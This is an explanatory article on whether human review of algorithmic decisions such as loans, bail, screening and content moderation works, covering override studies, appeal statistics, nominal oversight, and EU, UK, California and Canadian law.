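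Teachers kept harsh grades more often if the grades appeared to come from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated the extra distance from the fair grade at 0.30 points, or 22 percent. The raw difference in the table is smaller, about 14 percent. The apparent source made no detectable difference for lenient grades. The researchers think that a strict AI seemed more competent and more accountable. This explanation is less certain than the finding, because they asked about competence only after teachers had chosen a grade, and teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both cases.

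The child-welfare workers also corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high. For scores that were too high, their corrections were clear only at the very top of the scale. A score that is too high can lead to an unnecessary investigation, just as a harsh grade lowers a student's marks. In both settings, reviewers were more likely to leave an error alone if it hurt the person being judged. This pattern doesn't always hold, since the bail judges rejected recommendations to detain much more often than recommendations to release.

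People can also apply overrides unequally across groups. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research by the economist Alex Albright on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in detention grew after judges began to receive risk scores. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the scores more closely. Judges also overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. An algorithm that treated everyone alike would not have prevented this, because the difference came from the judges' overrides. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' use of the tool had widened the gap between Black and white children, or between richer and poorer neighbourhoods.

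Reviewers sometimes respond to the risk of blame rather than to the facts of a case. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions that judges made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. The results fit the idea that a lenient recommendation reduces the judge's risk of blame, because the judge can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime.

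Holding reviewers to account may make them override less often, but it doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain when they were about to face a contested partisan election. The judges' decisions returned to normal soon after the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so the judges seem to have jailed more people without making the public noticeably safer.

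### Letting AI direct human attention

If people are better at examining a case than at second-guessing a verdict, a system could show them where to look instead of giving them a conclusion. A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), came close to testing this. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the country's standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to one in which AI determined how many radiologists read it.

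The software scored every scan from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read scans scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas. The same study tested an older and a newer version of such a model on past scans. The older version gave its top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening, so most of them would have received a second reading.

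| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that emerged later, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The cancers that emerged later are the ones doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening. The trial's main purpose was to show that these would not become much more common, and they did not. The small drop in the table could be due to chance. Radiologists had about 44 percent fewer scans to read, according to Sánchez's review, which also gives the detection figures.

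The gain in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 7.9 per 1,000 women in one and 6.8 in the other. Some of the additional cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the trial ended, in which case finding them early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths or unnecessary diagnoses, so it can't show how many were of each kind.

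The trial also didn't test overrides. A radiologist read every scan in both groups, so there was no AI-only group to show whether the radiologists improved on the software. The trial does show that reducing human work need not make decisions worse. In this programme, two human readers were no better at finding cancers than one reader with the AI.

### When overrides are likely to help

The best reason to expect overrides to improve decisions is that reviewers may have information the system lacks. Child-welfare workers had the original records, while the physicians had little beyond the recording that the AI had supposedly analysed. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the student profiles that the model used, and they did not pick out its worst predictions either. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which AI predictions made radiologists more accurate on average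 only when they also received information about the patient's background.

Extra information helps only if people know how much weight to give it. The weaker bail judges saw the same reports as the better ones but used them badly. For example, they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did little to predict whether a defendant would misbehave. A loan officer who learns that an applicant has just signed a permanent job contract has a good reason to override a score, but the applicant seeming nervous probably isn't one.

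People also have to notice errors to correct them, and some kinds are much easier to notice than others. A radiologist can check healthy tissue that software has wrongly marked as suspicious, but nothing prompts a second look at a tumour it has failed to mark. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British radiology readers found a median of 71 percent of the cancers the software missed when they worked alone, and 39 percent when they worked with the software. The readers were few, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many difficult scans, but the drop is large. Warnings may help people notice errors. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of participants who had read that the AI could be wrong said afterwards that they had spotted mistakes, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. But people don't always correct the mistakes they spot, as the Greek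 teachers showed.

Experience is a less reliable protection than one might expect. It made no difference among the physicians who listened to heart sounds, and the better bail judges had served no longer than the others. The main evidence in its favour comes from an experiment with 27 radiologists, also described by Sánchez, in which some of the AI's suggestions were deliberately wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
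|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists were more accurate than less experienced ones, but they still got more than half of the ratings wrong. The AI was simulated and erred in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would, so the study shows that wrong advice can mislead radiologists but doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

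The kind of experience people have may matter more than how long they have worked. The child-welfare workers had learned to assess calls before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether workers hired later would do as well. There is some reason for concern. Sánchez reports that in examinations done without AI, experienced endoscopists in four Polish centres found precancerous growths 28.4 percent of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 percent of the time afterwards. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain the drop. If the cause was a loss of skill, using a system could gradually weaken people's ability to correct it.

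Feedback has the weakest direct evidence, since none of these studies varied how much reviewers learned about their results. But it is hard to see how people could improve without feedback, and many get a distorted picture. A bail judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but never learns which detained defendants would not have. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, with no detectable benefit. Doctors face a similar difficulty because they see one patient at a time. Sánchez describes a commercial sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before an outside evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases.

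A bank could give its loan officers better feedback than this by granting a random sample of the loans on which an officer and the software disagree, regardless of which one recommended refusal. Repayments would then show how often each had been right. Some of these loans would go bad, so the sample would have to be small. But the bank would learn whether its overrides pass the break-even point, and its officers would learn what happened to applicants they would have turned away.

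## What does an appeal to a person add?

At the fictional bank, the applicant who scored 38 can get a person to look at the file only by appealing. Unlike a review before the decision, an appeal takes the applicant's time and happens only if the applicant starts it. But it also lets the applicant supply new facts. If a disputed phone bill lowered the score, the applicant may have a letter from the phone company admitting its mistake, which neither the software nor an officer would have seen.

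In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) distinguish an appeal from recourse, which means changing the facts the software uses, for example by paying off a debt and applying again.

New facts matter because reviewers are most likely to improve on software when they know something it doesn't. But platforms commonly handle appeals with the same tools as the original review, and some give the second reviewer little or no additional information, according to *User Appeals*, TSPA's guide for people who work in content moderation. The guide supports keeping the two processes consistent, because if they often disagree, a platform may repeatedly restore and revoke the same penalty. However, a reviewer who has only the original information will tend to repeat any mistake caused by missing facts.

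*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) begins with such a case. Facebook, which required real names at the time, suspended the account of a man called Lance Brown Eyes. A moderator can't tell from a profile whether an unfamiliar name is real, but an identity document would help to settle it. The European Commission has since made a preliminary finding that Meta, which owns Facebook, did not let EU users add explanations or evidence to their appeals. Meta denies breaking the law and points to changes it has made, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

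### Who hears the appeal

People generally want a human to hear their appeal. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues had participants choose between review processes that differed in who reviewed the decision, how they did it and how long it took. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer.

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (2023), Lyons, Miller and Velloso examined why people prefer human review. They proposed that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favourable result, and that a human seems easier to influence than an algorithm. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives also preferred human reviewers more strongly.

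If that is the reason, people trust a human reviewer partly because they think they can win the appeal. This doesn't make the reviewer more accurate. An officer who responds to good arguments will correct some wrong refusals, but if the officer also responds to charm or persistence, they will approve some loans that the bank was right to refuse.

It also matters whether the reviewer is new to the case. *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021) cites research on procedural justice in which people thought an appeal was less fair if the original decision-maker heard it. When software made the decision, any officer who hears the appeal is formally new to the case. But an officer who starts with the software's "38, refuse" on the screen may not seem new to the applicant, and may not be very independent of the software.

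People want more from an appeal than a second verdict. In workshops that Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues held, social media users asked for representation, better communication and compassion. The Amsterdam hosts whom Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed wanted help understanding a decision, support from others in the same position, and a clear answer about who was responsible. A bank that answers an appeal with "we have reviewed your application and our decision stands" gives the applicant none of this, even if an officer spent an hour on the file.

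### A reassuring right and a disappointing appeal

In the loan experiment described earlier, a right to contest the refusal made the procedure seem fairer. But in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several forms of appeal in a large online experiment on content moderation. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the platform's decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made users feel more in control.

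The two experiments differed in their settings as well as their appeals, so they don't directly contradict each other. People may distrust a social media company more than a bank. Participants in the loan experiment were also judging a fictional customer's right to appeal, which is easy to imagine working well. Someone who has written an appeal knows more about what it involves.

An appeal can also fail to address a person's complaint. Yurrita, Verma and colleagues note that earlier research, including the content moderation experiment, found that people object to a system's purpose or to automation itself, as well as to the decision. A moderator who rechecks a post can restore it, but can't resolve an objection to software judging posts.

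Users can win an appeal without any independent person examining their case. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes from social media users in the EU, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In 72 percent of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. These rulings are not binding, and platforms don't consistently report whether they carry them out. Most of the defaults concerned suspended accounts, and the centre hears every week from frustrated users who won by default.

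### How many people appeal and how many win

The best recent figures come from American health insurance and European platforms.

| Setting | Appeals | Appeals that succeeded | Was the original decision automated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of 4.1 million denials | 80.7% | Not recorded |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025 | Number not published | 67% | Not recorded |
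| EU platforms, first two years of appeal rights | 165 million | 30% | Not stated |
| Very large EU platforms, second half of 2025 | 45.3 million with a known result | 39.1% | Not stated |
| Facebook posts removed in the EU, first half of 2025 | 2.25 million, against 23.8 million removals | 35% | 81% of removals were, but appeals are not split |
| Appeals Centre Europe, cases with content to review | 2,907 | 59% | Not stated |

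Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the US public health insurance programme used mainly by older people. Its insurers require approval in advance for some treatments. The health research organisation KFF compiled the 2024 figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Some insurers use AI to review requests, but the data don't show which denials it influenced. The high success rate of appeals is therefore evidence about insurers' denials in general, not a failure rate for AI.

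The drop from 80.7 to 67 percent does not show that appeals became less successful in 2025. The later figure, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers. KFF also weighted each insurer by its number of members, because insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

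The same analysis found lower success rates in two other insurance markets, 47 percent in Medicaid managed care and 43 percent in plans bought through the federal marketplace. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which doesn't happen in the other two markets. Federal inspectors have suggested that insurers examine first appeals more closely because of this. The markets differ in other ways too, but the explanation is plausible. If it is right, outside review also changes decisions in cases that never reach the independent reviewer.

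The platforms' 30 percent figure comes from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), and the 39.1 percent figure comes from Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of the platforms' official filings. Success rates in those filings range from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the online retailer SHEIN, which partly reflects differences in how platforms define complaints.

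Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) comes closest to connecting appeals with automation, because it gives figures on both for each type of violation. The percentages below are calculated from its counts for six of those types.

| Reason for removal | Removals that were automated | Appeals per 100 removals | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
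| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |

Appeals succeeded more often in the three heavily automated categories. Software may make more of the mistakes that a second look can correct, such as flagging a harmless link as malicious. But nudity is also easier to check than hate, so moderators may find it easier to admit an error in nudity cases. Some appeals concern removals from before the period, and Meta does not say how many of the successful ones challenged an automated removal. It also does not say whether a person decided each appeal. The median decision on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours.

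### Why reversals do not reveal the error rate

Maynard calls the share of complaints that succeed the closest thing to a "self-graded error rate", but it is a poor substitute for one because most people don't complain.

Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 applications, 100 applicants appeal, and the bank reverses 80 of those refusals. If the appeal rulings are right, 80 of the refusals were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has re-examined the other 900. If all of those were right, the bank wrongly refused 80 of 1,000 applicants, or 8 percent. If all of them were wrong, it wrongly refused 980, or 98 percent. In general:

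**lowest possible share of wrong refusals = share appealed × share of appeals that succeed**

**highest possible share of wrong refusals = 1 − (share appealed × share of appeals that fail)**

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5 percent of denials were appealed, and 80.7 percent of those appeals succeeded. Assuming the appeals were decided correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be as low as 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9 percent, and as high as 1 − (0.115 × 0.193), or about 98 percent. The success rate on appeal is therefore compatible with nearly any level of accuracy in the original denials.

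The true figure is probably well below the upper limit, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. Figures for traditional Medicare in 2022 fit this idea. Patients or their doctors appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for medical equipment and supplies and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 percent of denials and won 26.3 percent of the appeals. But the pattern isn't reliable. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser had both the smallest share of denials appealed (1.6 percent) and the lowest success rate (51 percent).

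The calculation also assumes that every appeal ruling is right, and that a reversal means the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that a request may have lacked a required document, in which case the insurer correctly applied its rules to an incomplete file and the appeal supplied what was missing. An insurer might also give in to a weak appeal because fighting it costs more than the treatment.

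The opposite mistake is to treat every decision without a successful appeal as correct. Meta publishes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that it later reverses, which was 4.1 percent for Facebook and Instagram together. But Meta cautions that some restored content was not removed in error and that some errors do not lead to restoration. For posts on Facebook alone, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese. The software may be less accurate in some languages, or speakers of some languages may appeal more.

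A platform can lose many appeals even when most of its decisions are correct, because only some users appeal. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, reported that later checks confirmed 97.6 percent of TikTok's automated decisions in the second half of 2025 as correct. In Maynard's analysis, TikTok reversed 46.2 percent of the decisions that users complained about in the same period. Both figures could be accurate. If 5 percent of users complained and 46.2 percent of them won, TikTok would have reversed only 2.3 percent of its decisions. We still would not know how many of the other 95 percent had a good case.

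Selection affects independent bodies too. Maynard calculates that 85.5 percent of their decisions went against the platforms, and suggests that the cases that reach them may be stronger or that platforms may be too lenient when reviewing their own decisions. Default rulings probably explain much of the figure. At Appeals Centre Europe, 88 percent of decisions went against the platform when defaults are included, but 59 percent did when staff could see the content.

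To find its error rate, the bank would have to re-examine some refusals that nobody appealed. If it drew 90 of the 900 at random and found 9 wrong, it could estimate that about 90 of the 900 were wrong. Adding the 80 successful appeals would give 170 wrong refusals in 1,000, or 17 percent. This check would help the bank measure its system's errors but would do nothing for applicants outside the sample. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in hiring, where an audit for bias can protect whole groups but gives no individual applicant a second review.

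### Who appeals and who does not

About 3.6 million Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 went unchallenged. Some patients presumably accepted that the insurer was right or chose another treatment. But KFF describes the appeals process as complicated and time-consuming. A doctor can appeal on a patient's behalf, so a patient's chances may depend on whether the doctor's office has someone to do the paperwork.

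Many people also expect an appeal to achieve nothing. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) describes Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users who had had content removed, which included 230 people who had appealed and 245 who had not. Some of those who had not appealed didn't know how, and others didn't expect a response. Those who did appeal reported difficulties with the process.

The people most exposed to wrong removals may face the greatest obstacles when they appeal. *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* (Are, 2025) examines the barriers that users met in the platforms' automated appeals after losing content or accounts. The users included activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQIA+ people. These users often post about sex or politics, where software can easily mistake education or protest for a violation. The study covers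 people who had lost content or accounts, so it can't show how their experience compares with that of users in general.

Appealing can also carry a risk. EU law lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, and Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, nearly all by YouTube. Some of these people were surely abusing the system, but a user who can't tell whether a complaint will count as baseless has a reason not to file one.

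It is unclear how much of a barrier language is to appealing. Appeals Centre Europe accepts forms in only seven languages, yet Lithuania, Cyprus and Slovakia, whose official languages are not among them, were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. These countries are small enough that a few active organisations could account for much of the total, so the ranking is weak evidence of how easily an ordinary Lithuanian speaker can appeal.

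People don't seem especially reluctant to challenge a machine. Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, found that survey respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely to say they would take legal steps over a bad decision by an algorithm than over one by a human, but the survey didn't test whether they would actually do so. The figures for insurers and platforms don't record the income or education of people who appeal, so they can't show how far appeals favour those who are better off.

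An organisation can reduce this inequality by treating a successful appeal as a sign that the same error may have affected other people. Some of Meta's software removes posts that match a list of content Meta has judged to violate its rules, so one wrong entry can cause many wrong removals. Meta says it monitors how often people appeal and win, and re-examines an entry if the numbers look abnormal. If the bank learned from one applicant's letter that a phone company had reported false debts, it could search for other refusals that relied on that company's records and correct any errors without waiting for those applicants to appeal.

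## When is human involvement only nominal?

Human involvement is nominal when a person formally makes a decision but has little influence on it. A low override rate doesn't prove this, since the software may be accurate. A loan officer who changes one proposal in a hundred still has influence if the officer could have changed the other 99 and would have noticed a good reason to.

### What real influence requires

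The officer needs the authority to change the result, and an "override" button doesn't guarantee that authority. The fictional bank might let officers refuse people who scored above the cut-off but not approve anyone below it, such as the applicant with 38 points. Earlier steps can also leave a reviewer with little to decide. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, points out that content moderators see only the posts that software flags as suspicious but doesn't remove automatically. The moderators then tick boxes that correspond to the platform's policies.

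The officer also needs competence, meaning knowledge of both lending and the software. Someone who has never assessed a loan without a score will struggle to tell when a score is odd. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that professionals develop this judgement partly by talking to each other, and that a precise-looking score may discourage them from asking a colleague. Banks draws on research about professional expertise in general, so this is a plausible risk rather than a measured effect on reviewers.

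Without information beyond the score, the officer can only agree or guess. But more information doesn't help much if the reviewer interprets it the same way the system does. AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025) describes an event where participants studied one system from healthcare and one from welfare. They concluded that developers had built both on the biased intuitions of the same professionals who were supposed to check the systems for unfairness.

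Reviewers need enough time for the cases they get. If a proper review takes 15 minutes and the bank allows an average of three, the officer can properly review at most 40 of the month's 200 referrals. Employers are tempted to keep reviews short because every minute of checking reduces the savings from automation. Clyde goes too far, though, in arguing that an organisation with enough staff to review every decision faithfully wouldn't need the software, because those staff could make the decisions themselves. Comparing a payslip with an income figure is quicker than assessing a loan from scratch.

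Finally, the officer must be able to disagree without being punished. The Polish job-centre clerks had the authority to change a profile but feared trouble if they used it. An employer can also penalise disagreement through the way it measures performance. If the bank counts the bad loans that officers approve by overriding the score, but not the good customers they turn away by following it, officers will learn to follow the score.

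A reviewer who lacks any one of these five things may have little influence, even with the other four. For example, having plenty of time doesn't help an officer who can't change the result. Having all five doesn't guarantee good decisions, since influential reviewers can make decisions worse, as most of the bail judges did.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

One way to identify a nominal review is to plant known errors and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend this for people who supervise AI agents, but a bank could do the same. It could add 20 wrongly proposed refusals to each officer's queue, each with a payslip that reveals the mistake. Two officers with the same override rate might get very different results:

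| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary proposals changed | 2 of 200 | 2 of 200 |
| Planted errors corrected | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

Officer A probably changes few ordinary proposals because few are wrong. Officer B's involvement is close to nominal, but the test doesn't show why. B might be short of time, unable to read the payslips properly or afraid of the manager. The bank could give B fewer files for a month and repeat the test to see whether time was the problem.

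Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could also use to judge staff performance. Officers who know about the test may learn to look for wrong payslips and check everything else less carefully.

### What the law counts as involvement

A law that restricts only fully automated decisions gives organisations a reason to add a person, even if that person does nothing useful. Lawmakers have dealt with this in different ways.

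| Law | What it requires of human involvement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
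| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A decision counts as solely automated without "meaningful human involvement" | In force since February 2026 |
| California's privacy regulations | The reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision | Businesses must comply from January 2027 |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The required involvement depends on the decision's impact | Applies to federal government |

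Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. If "solely" were taken literally, an organisation could avoid the rule by having someone click "approve". European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidance, quoted by Green, that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Under the guidance, the reviewer also needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

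The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have had no remedy, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

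This makes influence more important than formal authority, but influence is hard to prove. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The bank might have refused many of the same people anyway, based on their account statements. As in Dane County, showing how much the bank relied on the score would require comparing decisions made with and without it. An applicant can't run that experiment, so a court may still prefer the simpler test of how often a low score leads to refusal.

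Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported in March that an early compromise text among member states seemed to drop the idea. Member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still had to negotiate a final text. The existing article therefore continues to apply.

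The UK has put the word "meaningful" into its legislation on human involvement. Anyone assessing whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The legislation doesn't specify how much time or information a reviewer needs, though ministers can add detail through regulations. The test of human involvement is now clearer, but organisations that fail it face fewer restrictions than before, because the same reform allowed solely automated decisions in more situations, provided that people can get human intervention afterwards.

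California's regulations describe the reviewer's task in more detail. The reviewer must analyse the output along with other relevant information, not just glance at it. A business whose reviewers meet this standard falls outside the rules on automated decisions, which cover areas such as jobs and housing. Businesses therefore have a strong incentive to overstate what their reviewers do, and an outsider would find it hard to check.

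Canada's directive bases the required human involvement on the impact of the decision. At the lower two of its four impact levels, a system may decide without direct human involvement. For decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact, under the 2021 version that Green quotes, there must be specific points for human intervention and "the final decision must be made by a human". This concentrates human effort on the most serious cases. But an official could meet the final-decision requirement by spending four seconds on each file, so the directive's effect depends on what happens at those intervention points.

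The EU AI Act makes the companies that build and use a high-risk system responsible for effective oversight. High-risk uses include credit scoring and software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. AlgoSoc notes that organisations must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

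These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

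The delay could have a lasting effect, because systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A bank that installs credit-scoring software in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might never have to comply with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

### The Uber drivers

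The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide in April 2023 whether Uber's reviewers had any real influence. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of several drivers in the UK and Portugal whom it suspected of fraud. The drivers argued that software had dismissed them and demanded an explanation under the GDPR. Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious activity, which a specialist team in Kraków then investigated, and that two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

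A lower court had accepted this account in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that its employees' involvement was much more than a "purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about how it had reached the decisions.

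Uber's process met the most obvious requirement, since the employees could decide against closing an account. Requiring two people to agree is a weaker safeguard than it looks if both see only the same alert, because they may make the same mistake. Talking to the driver might have given them a fact that the software lacked, such as an innocent reason for an unusual route.

The court decided that Uber's evidence was too weak, which doesn't prove that the employees were careless or that the drivers were innocent. Uber might have won with better records of what its reviewers read and how often they rejected an alert. The ruling is a useful precedent for people who challenge automated decisions, because they usually can't see how a company's reviewers work.

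EU law has since become more specific about this kind of work. Under the Platform Work Directive, a person must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. Companies must also protect reviewers from dismissal or other punishment for doing their job, which addresses the fear of disagreeing with the system. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so it is too early to know whether it changes what reviewers do.

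### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Better definitions might not help if people can't do what the law expects. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" involvement. Green argues that all three approaches wrongly assume people can reliably detect an algorithm's mistakes and correct its biases, when most research suggests they can do neither.

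In Green's view, rules that require human supervision can be harmful as well as ineffective. Legislators worry that an algorithm is inaccurate or unfair, so they allow it only if a person supervises it. The person can't fix the problem, but the supervision makes the algorithm seem acceptable, so an agency can use a system that it might otherwise have had to improve or abandon.

Green's main example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling in Eric Loomis's case. The court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction in this, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence, and the court's concerns about accuracy and fairness still apply to one that does.

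The court could answer that a score may be one of many factors, and so affect some sentences without determining any. This position is coherent, but it depends on judges giving the score the right weight. The court had no evidence that judges could do this, and later research on bail suggests that many can't.

Green also objects to treating frequent overrides as proof of meaningful oversight. Some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree with a system too often, its decisions may count as solely automated. Such guidance could encourage reviewers to override the system just to meet a target, and if the system is accurate, most of those overrides would be wrong. Green argues that an agency should improve or drop an algorithm that needs frequent correction.

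Research since 2022 mostly supports the first part of Green's argument. But the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, whom Green mentions as an exception, show that people with good independent information can sometimes do what the law expects.

The claim that oversight makes bad algorithms acceptable has less direct support. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion when they defend a system. Austria's employment service, for example, praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but answered critics by calling it a "second opinion" for staff to review. This doesn't show that the agency would have given up the algorithm without that defense.

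### Institutional oversight

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, would be banned outright. For others, the agency would consider how much individual judgement a decision needs and how far tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

| | Little need for individual judgement | Great need for individual judgement |
|---|---|---|
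| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

In the top-left and bottom-right cells, Green would let an algorithm assist people only if research showed that it improved their decisions. The agency would have to test the people and the algorithm together, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. It would publish the results and seek approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for the approval step is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the algorithm.

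This would reveal some nominal reviews before they affected anyone, and it would make senior officials answer for choosing the system. If the officers in a trial corrected only one planted error in 20, the agency could not claim they were an effective safeguard.

The proposal also has weaknesses. Reviewers may behave differently after months of routine work than they did in a short trial. An elected council could approve a poor system because few members understand the evidence, and its approval might give the public the same false reassurance that a human reviewer does. Green considers public participation in these decisions an open challenge. The requirement to produce evidence seems easier to defend than the vote, because the evidence would be useful whoever made the final choice.

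### Who takes the blame

A reviewer with little influence can still end up with most of the responsibility. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The reviewer absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Green, who cites Elish's work, describes a case in Detroit in which police wrongly arrested a Black man after facial recognition software matched him to the wrong picture. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief said the technology had not failed, but had also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief and the companies had put the software into use.

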